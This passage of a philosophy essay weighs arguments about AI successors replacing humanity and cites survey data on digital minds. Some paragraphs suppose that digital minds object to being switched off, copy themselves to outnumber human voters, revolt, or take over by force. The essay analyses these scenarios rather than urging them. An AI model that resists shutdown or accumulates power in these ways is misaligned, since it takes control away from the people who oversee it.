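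Machines that can argue would challenge this loyalty more than animals do. Williams says that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, but that anyone who thought the same about his aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem. Machines able to run a civilization could presumably ask why they should give way to us, and "because we are human" would give them no reason to, though it might persuade other humans.

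It is also unclear who counts as human. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon. Most of us probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species membership doesn't matter. Grau replies that "human" here is an everyday idea of our own kind that doesn't depend on chemistry, so our silicon neighbors would still be human. If he is right, loyalty to humanity might eventually include some machines. Hanson already regards computer emulations of human brains as far more human than other AI. But people may be less flexible than this suggests, since De Freitas's participants were less comfortable with photographs of people when told the photographs showed robots.

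Williams's claim that the universe has no point of view also counts against some arguments for creating artificial successors. Truthdig quotes Larry Page describing digital life as the desirable next step in "cosmic evolution," and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber saying that there is grandeur in helping the universe become more complex. If nothing matters to the universe, neither idea is a reason to do anything. Shiller's argument is unaffected, because it requires only that artificial lives could go very well for those who live them.

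### What remains after debunking

Even a successful debunking argument only removes unease as a reason against machine successors, without supplying a reason in favor of them. If unease had moved someone from a 50 percent to an 80 percent chance that successors would be bad, they should return to 50 percent but would have no reason to drop to 20.

Shiller has a separate argument for replacement, so discrediting the unease would help him a great deal if nothing else counted against his proposal. But *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why the idea of succession spreads, lists several objections that don't rely on unease. One is that we understand consciousness and value too poorly to know what we would be destroying. Another is that the loss might be irreversible, which would trouble even someone with no attachment to humanity. If people wait, they can still choose replacement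 later.

Enthusiasm for successors also has psychological causes, which are the essay's main subject. It suggests that many AI developers know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic but still want to see themselves as heroes. They may also grieve at the thought that humans will become obsolete, and want to be on the winning side. Believing that machines are our rightful heirs relieves these tensions. Vox describes a researcher from a major AI company who said he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

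The same three steps apply to this enthusiasm. People who want to feel heroic would welcome machine successors whether or not the successors would be good, so their enthusiasm is no evidence that the successors would be good. The first step is again the weakest. The essay doesn't measure what causes the enthusiasm, and it openly calls successionism false and dangerous. A critic could tell an equally neat story about people who fear AI, perhaps that they enjoy knowing a terrible secret.

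But suppose the story is true of some people. In the earlier example, a person's calm lowered the chance that the successor was bad from 50 to 20 percent, because only people who reacted to what it was like could be calm. Now suppose that, of 100 people, 60 would be uneasy about any successor, 20 would welcome any successor, and 20 would react to what it is like, with 16 of them uneasy about a bad one and 4 about a good one. A person's calm then lowers the chance only from 50 to 40 percent, and a person's unease raises it only to about 54, so neither reaction is strong evidence.

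A successionist can correctly answer that Shiller gave reasons, and that his motives are no more relevant to them than Marx's skin disease was to Marx's arguments. But the motives of people who argue against succession are equally irrelevant to their arguments.

### What each explanation of the unease implies

So far the unease has been assumed to come from threatened identity, which is only one of the three main explanations. The other two lead to different conclusions about whether the unease can be set aside.

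| If the unease comes from | It should fade when people | What it would tell us about machine successors |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation mismatch | get used to machines that feel | That they are unfamiliar |
| Category violation | agree on what kind of thing they are | That we don't know how to classify them |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | feel secure about their place, or stop valuing it | That people would lose something they care about |

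Unease from expectation mismatch would be the easiest to set aside, because good and bad successors would both be unfamiliar at first.

Unease at a machine that doesn't fit our categories would mostly reflect how we sort things. People don't think worse of the platypus because it has fur and lays eggs. But classification matters more for machines, because the law treats persons and property very differently. If we can't tell which a machine is, we may not know what we owe it. That is a good reason to hesitate before building one, but it has little bearing on whether the machine's life would be worth living.

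Only the third explanation, threatened identity, connects the unease with what people value about being human. That connection makes the unease harder to dismiss than if it came from simple surprise, so debunkers would have a stronger case if they argued that people just aren't used to machines that feel. None of these explanations discredits fears about safety and control, which seem to cause more of the resistance to robots than injured pride does. Those fears respond to something relevant, because a successor that took over by force would be worse for that reason.

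### If machines ask for freedom

Public attitudes could change a great deal if people came to believe that some machines were conscious. Few people now think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. The social scientist Lucius Caviola put the share at about 23 percent in an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*.

Experts gave much higher estimates. Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed 67 of them about "digital minds," meaning computer systems with subjective experience and at least a typical human's capacity for well-being. The median answers were a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible and a 50 percent chance that the first will exist by 2050. The experts expected that within ten years of the first one, digital minds would together have as much capacity for well-being as all 8 billion humans. Caviola warns that people who study digital minds may be those who already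 thought them likely, but AI researchers whom he and other colleagues recruited in a different way gave similar answers.

Much would then depend on what the machines wanted. Caviola distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve people from those that want to run their own lives. The first kind might surprise people but would leave humans in charge. The second kind would object to being switched off, ask for wages and demand the vote, which would threaten humanity's place much more concretely. Companies might build the second kind anyway, because some customers would find a companion with no wishes of its own inauthentic. Other people might think it wrong to create a mind designed for servitude.

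People should find it easier to grant digital minds rights as these minds become common if their unease comes from expectation mismatch, but if it comes from threatened identity, opposition could grow with each new demand, even among people who are fond of their own digital companions. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey predicted that within a decade of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protections from harm for them, and about a third would support civil rights beyond that.

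Digital minds might gain rights despite public opposition. A court could extend existing legal protections to some of them before any legislature voted, and governments would find such rights hard to take back. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, they could soon outnumber human voters. Even with human values, they might decide that resources should go to digital minds, which could live well on much less than humans need. Humanity could lose control through a series of decisions that each seemed fair, without anyone ever asking people whether they wanted successors. Caviola is very unsure how plausible this is.

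An objection based on loyalty to humanity is therefore strongest before such machines exist, when refusing to build them excludes nobody. Refusing freedom to machines that already want it would be much closer to the exclusion that Singer condemns. Hanson also thinks refusing them freedom would be dangerous, because enslaved AIs might revolt. Caviola tentatively suggests separate jurisdictions, perhaps with humans governing Earth and digital minds governing the rest of the accessible universe. This resembles Williams's proposal to keep a distance from his repulsive aliens, and it would protect humanity's place only as long as the machines respected the border.
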